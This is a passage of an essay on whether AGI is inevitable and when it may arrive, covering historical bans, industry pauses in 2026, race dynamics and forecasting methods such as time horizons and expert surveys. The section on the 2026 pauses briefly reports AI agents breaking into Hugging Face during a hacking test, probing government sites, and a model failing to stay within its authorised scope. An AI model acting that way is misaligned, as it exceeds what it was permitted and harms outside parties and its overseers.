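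- **Human challenge trials.** In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These cases suggest that a large potential benefit doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology, and that restraint can reinforce itself. Builders of nuclear plants had been learning to make them more cheaply, but as they built fewer, they learned less and costs stayed high. Neglect made the technology harder to adopt, which is the opposite of Bostrom's mechanism.

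But restraint can also end quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

AI Impacts gives a good reason to be cautious about its own examples. The benefits of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine go to society, so it isn't clear that any company or government gave up a fortune. With AI, a company can expect to keep much more of the value it creates.

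Human reproductive cloning is similarly weak evidence. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human baby is probably feasible. Most countries ban the practice, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has done it. Sandberg thinks the bans have worked because very few people want to clone themselves. Many people do want what an AGI could do, so a ban on AGI might not work as well.

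The nuclear-pulse rocket had more support. Between 1958 and 1965, engineers on Project Orion in the United States designed a spaceship that would throw small atomic bombs behind it and ride the explosions. In theory, it could have carried far heavier loads to the planets than chemical rockets can. They flew a small model with ordinary explosives, but a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the funding ended soon afterwards. Nobody has built such a ship. AI Impacts lists a related case, the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

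A believer in the completion conjecture can answer that sixty years is a short time. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it, and then allowed it. No finite period of restraint can refute a claim about what will happen eventually. But the cases do refute the stronger claim that people quickly build whatever is feasible and useful.

None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but he finds that bans tend to hold if a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, and if a single authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail if small groups can develop it cheaply and out of sight, if the incentives are strong, and if many parties are involved.

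By these standards, a ban on AGI would be difficult but not hopeless. Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But AI Impacts says that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Demand is also enormous, and companies in several countries are competing. Programs are easy to copy too, which is one reason the American government failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s.

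AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can prevent its spread. Innovation requires capital, educated people and a stable legal system, whereas other countries can copy a technology once it exists. If that is right, the best time to restrain AGI is before anyone has built it.

### Competition and the pauses of 2026

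The financial incentives in AI are very large. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. But some AI companies voluntarily slowed down in 2026, which they could not have done if competition for such sums left them no choice.

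In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

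In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

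Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more deliberate restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

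The companies evidently had some choice, since they gave up weeks of work and a product launch, but none of them abandoned the effort to build more capable AI. OpenAI paused in response to particular failures and meant to continue once it had fixed them. Its competitors didn't wait. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

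Competition had already weakened one promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The people at West Point had reasoned similarly about governments: stopping is pointless if a rival carries on.

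The American government has also declined to impose a slowdown. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The safety accord that he and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks about advanced AI, but they did not agree to stop developing it.

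A pause by some companies could greatly delay AGI but would have little effect on whether it ever arrives. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of building it each year. Together they have a yearly chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and the average wait is about ten years. If nine of them stop for ever, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the average wait rises to a hundred years, but the last group will still eventually succeed if it never stops. To prevent AGI permanently, every group able to build it would have to stop, and so would any that became able to later.

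### Is talk of inevitability self-fulfilling?

Some critics object that people who call AGI inevitable help to make it so. Suppose the head of an AI company would prefer that nobody built an AGI. She values a world without AGI at 0, a world in which her company builds it first at −1, and a world in which a rival does at −3. If she goes ahead, we can assume that her company builds it first, for a value of −1. If she holds back, a rival goes ahead with probability *r*, so the expected value is −3*r*. Holding back is therefore better only if *r* is less than one third.

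If the head of the rival company has the same preferences, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Neither builds an AGI if both expect restraint, but both build one if they expect a race, even though they would prefer a world without it. Persuading them that AGI is inevitable raises *r* and could move them from restraint to a race.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939, refugee physicists urged the American government to take the possibility of such a bomb seriously because they feared Germany would build one. Germany never came close, but this fear helped lead the United States to build the bomb.

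The calculation assumes that the head of the company doesn't want an AGI. If she gives a value of +5 to building it first, because of the profits or the diseases it might cure, she will go ahead whatever she expects the rival to do, and talk of inevitability won't affect her decision. The history of the atomic bomb also supports the view that people will keep building without a rival. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving the project for that reason.

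Warnings that AGI is coming can also be useful. If AGI is very likely, a society that expects to stop it may fail to prepare for it. Fear of what an AGI might do could also lead people to agree on restrictions they would otherwise have rejected.

The charge is fair against people who call AGI inevitable to argue that nobody should bother trying to stop or slow it. It is much weaker against a claim with stated conditions. Chalmers, for example, explicitly allows that people might decide not to create such systems, so his conclusion gives nobody a reason to think the decision is out of their hands.

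## What does physical possibility tell a forecaster about the date?

A forecaster can split the chance that an AGI will exist by year *t* into two factors:

P(AGI by *t*) = P(possible) × P(AGI by *t*, if possible).

The Turing principle is evidence only about the first factor, whether physics allows a programmed computer to be an AGI. The second factor is whether people find the program, can pay for the hardware, and choose to build it.

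Suppose a forecaster is 99 per cent sure that AGI is possible and, if it is, gives it a constant yearly chance of 10 per cent. After *n* years, her chance of AGI is

0.99 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which reaches one half after about seven years. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, it takes about 70 years. The table gives this median waiting time for other degrees of confidence.

| Confidence that AGI is possible | Median if the yearly chance is 10% | Median if the yearly chance is 1% |
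|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6 years | 69 years |
| 99% | 6.7 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 7.7 years | 81 years |
| 60% | 17 years | 178 years |
| 40% | None | None |

At a yearly chance of 10 per cent, a forecaster who goes from 90 per cent confidence that strong AI is physically possible to certainty brings her median date forward by only about a year. Raising the yearly chance from 1 to 10 per cent brings it forward by more than sixty years. The probability she gives to strong AI ever arriving can't exceed her confidence that it is possible, which is why the last row has no median, but that confidence barely affects the date unless she has serious doubts.

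Years of failure are also evidence against possibility. If someone starts out 90 per cent confident that AGI is possible, and gives it a 10 per cent chance of being built each year if it is, then after thirty years without one her confidence should fall to about 28 per cent. She could instead decide that her yearly estimate was too high, which is the more natural conclusion for anyone who trusts the physics.

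### Right about possibility, wrong about the date

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of memory would imitate human conversation so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a person. By 2000, home computers commonly had that much memory (125 megabytes), but no program could do what he described. He was roughly right about the hardware but underestimated how long people would need to find the program. Programs that could hold such conversations arrived with the language models of the 2020s.

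Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had some reason for confidence, since in the 1950s he had helped write a program that proved theorems of logic. But in 1985 the leading AI programs still did only specialized tasks, such as advising doctors on infections. Simon's reasons for believing that machines could think gave him no way to estimate how much work remained.

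People who believe strong AI is possible have also given dates that were too late. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) warns that checking that result could take several years, but he counts the survey's estimate among the clearest recent misses.

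Todd compared several groups' predictions for the previous eighteen months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September, when Todd had expected 32 per cent by the end of 2026.

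These scores come from one period of fast progress, in which anyone who habitually expects fast progress would score well. They also concern events a year or two ahead. Nobody can yet check whether the same people are good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to use facts about brains to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with the techniques of 2020.

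Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Carlsmith estimates, it performs 10²⁴ in about thirty years (10⁹ seconds) of learning. The evolution anchor is the number of operations performed by all animal nervous systems since they first appeared, which she put at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much training a neural network would need if it did about as much computation as a brain.

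The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and neither gives a date. To get one, Cotra also had to assume, roughly, that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed just as often, and that companies double their spending on the largest training run every two years. Together these trends multiply effective computation by about two and a half each year. At that rate, it takes about 43 years to cover a factor of 10¹⁷. If all three trends were twice as fast, it would take about 22 years, even if beliefs about brains stayed the same.

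Cotra's median was around 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation. According to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on the wiki page *ai 2027*, a date centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Better knowledge of the brain can't explain this shift. Zanichelli and colleagues' more recent estimate of the computation in a human brain is higher than Carlsmith's, which would have made the date later. Cotra's method also depends on the assumption that known methods will work with enough computation. According to the same passage, people who still give distant dates mostly expect current methods to fail.

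### The length of tasks that AI can do

A newer approach extrapolates what AI systems can do instead of the computation that goes into them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at four out of five tasks that take a person an hour.

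In April 2026 the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts the institute was surveying at the time expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

To extrapolate, a forecaster chooses a target and a doubling time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes a month of work at 80 per cent reliability as the target, because AI that reaches it might start to speed up AI research substantially. With a doubling time of 170 days, the target was four years away.

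The Mythos figure would have to double nearly six times to reach a month of work, or about 167 hours. At 170 days per doubling, the target date is around the end of 2028. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for tasks that models complete 50 per cent of the time. If the 80 per cent horizon grew that fast, the target date would be in autumn 2027.

The doubling time may also change. Suppose that the first doubling takes 170 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for *all* the doublings is then

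170 + 153 + 137.7 + … = 170 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,700 days,

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than five years, much as the accelerating machine finishes infinitely many steps in two moments. A constant doubling time never produces an infinite horizon. The two curves look alike at first, so a few years of noisy measurements may not distinguish them. Redwood Research found such an acceleration plausible, but also expected growth in computing power to slow down towards the end of the four years.

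METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models could already complete tasks of that length half the time. Even with perfect measurements, it would be unclear which horizon to look for. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, pointed out in August 2026 that nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

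The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Its simplest model assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed to replace human programmers at 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

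5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, which comes from a METR study, and with that value the same calculation takes until the spring of 2030. His estimate of the doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Programming is also only one kind of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70 per cent. If the trend continues, their success rate on most text-based tasks will be 88 to 97 per cent by 2030.

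This is good evidence that progress is broad, but the standard is "minimally sufficient quality", and the tasks are ones that language models could plausibly do. High success on separate tasks also doesn't guarantee success at a whole job. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of completing each of a project's twenty steps, independently of the others, it completes all twenty only about 36 per cent of the time unless someone notices and corrects its mistakes.

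### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Surveys and forecasting websites combine many people's judgements instead of following one trend. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, from December 2024. The website Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its figures below are from July 2026.

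*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, dated 10 November. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports an October interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
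| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, second question | Machines that could automate every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a Turing test, a language-puzzle test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
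| Metaculus, first general AI | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test and difficult exams, writes programs, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

The institute's median of 2050 is easy to misread. It applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80 per cent. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050:

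0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

In the same way, the experts' estimates of 25 per cent by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065 fall to 20 and 60 per cent, so the chance doesn't reach one half until about 2057. This is an illustration, because the product of two group medians may not match any individual's belief.

The question behind the 80 per cent was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The other 20 per cent includes cases where AGI is possible but comes later, costs too much, or never gets built, so the 80 per cent is also not the experts' confidence that AGI is possible.

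In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in 2016 and is now 2042. The date for automating every occupation is 56 years later, which is very hard to make sense of, because such machines could do all the tasks in every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording may explain part of it.

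Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited to that survey replied, and those at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less. The single date for each question also depends on statistical choices that it doesn't show. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and decide how to combine the curves.

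Individual forecasts have moved faster than the surveys. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gave the milestone a 60 per cent chance by January 2030. By November he and his co-authors expected a more advanced system, able to replace a company's human researchers as well, to arrive in 2027.

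A METR report was the main reason for the November change. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

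They were right to revise a model that had failed so badly, but that failure is also a reason for caution about the revised forecast, which they published quickly and say may contain errors. Their methods mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2.

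Hassabis has also shortened his estimate. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and by October 2026 he expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide. He acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in November, according to Inc. Russia. The change followed a series of scientific results, many of which still lacked independent checks.

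### Why the dates differ

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions of AGI. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) discusses an extreme case. The last prediction for the following year in the *State of AI Report 2026* is simply "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, so readers will have no agreed way to score the prediction. Hassabis has proposed a much more demanding test, described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

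Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also report that how a question is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

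Few of these disagreements are about physics. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when they expected AGI. Four of them (3.9 per cent) thought nobody could ever build AGI, while 22.3 per cent thought it already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, but it shows how widely people can disagree about the date even when nearly all of them accept that AGI is possible.

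These researchers disagreed much more about methods. Of them, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would take a fundamental discovery, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. Hassabis thinks today's systems still need to learn continuously from experience, keep track of information over long tasks, and reason more consistently. People who agree with his list can still disagree about whether each item needs a year of engineering or a new idea.

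The institute's figures limit how much doubts about physics could matter. If the experts' missing 20 per cent came entirely from doubts about whether AGI is possible, removing those doubts would bring their median forward from about 2057 to 2050. The new median would still be more than twenty years later than Hassabis's estimate.

The forecasters also make different assumptions about what people will choose to do. The AI Futures Project gives dates for a world that develops AI as fast as technology allows, whereas the institute's question has no such condition. Someone who expected a long pause could accept both forecasts. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down, and if it does, their dates can't be tested.

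Nearly all recent estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews predictions from five groups of experts and finds that all five had shortened their estimates, though none seemed especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between separate methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. But the forecasters all see the same new models and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked in isolation. Some individual estimates have also moved later, such as Eli Lifland's median for AGI, which went from 2031 to 2035 during 2025.

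An older survey of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence between about 2040 and 2050, and 90 per cent by 2075. The even-odds dates are close to those the institute's experts and the AI Impacts respondents give now, although the definitions differ. So a typical expert's date is not far from the one experts gave before modern language models existed, and the more dramatic predictions of 2026 come from people who have changed their minds about the pace of progress.

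### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Karl Popper argued that all such predictions have a limit. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know. Someone in 1900 who could have predicted the content of Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, would already have had the theory. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it.

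Deutsch made a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he distinguished prediction from prophecy, the attempt to know what nobody can yet know. He pointed out that people in 1900 did not think nuclear power was unlikely, because they had never conceived of it. He believes that AGI needs a theory of creativity that nobody has. If he is right, nobody can use the theory's contents to work out how long it will take to find.

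The usual reply is that people can forecast how often something happens without knowing the details. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, for decades engineers could predict roughly how many transistors would fit on a chip before anyone knew all the techniques required.

This reply works best when there are many similar events to count. Suppose that breakthroughs of the right size happen at random, once every twenty years on average. If AGI needs one more, the chance that it comes within twenty years is

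1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63 per cent.

If AGI needs three missing ideas, the chance that all three come in time is about 8 per cent. A historian might be able to estimate the rate at which such ideas arrive, but nobody can count the missing ones without knowing a good deal about what they are. Popper and Deutsch have a point here. Extrapolating task lengths avoids the counting, but it assumes that whatever ideas are needed will keep arriving fast enough to maintain the trend.

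A forecaster could try to use only the record of past failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After *m* years of failure, it gives a chance of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1) that the next *n* years will fail too. AI research got its name in 1956, so after 70 years of failure the rule gives an even chance of success within another 71 years, by about 2097. It would also have given researchers in 1956 an even chance of success within a year, which was absurd. Today's estimate depends on the same starting assumption, so it is a poor substitute for evidence about how AI is progressing.

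The argument from unpredictability also applies to predictions that AGI is far away. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* reproduces parts of a New York Times article from 2025. Many of the scientists in the article think AGI needs a new idea, which "could arrive tomorrow", though the industry would then need years to develop it. That development time is a reason to doubt the very shortest forecasts, but nobody knows how long the idea will take to find, so its absence isn't a reason to expect a long wait.

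Deutsch's remark that there is no sign of AGI being imminent has the same weakness. If the missing idea is unpredictable, people should not expect a sign before someone has it. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. The first nuclear reactor began operating nine years later.
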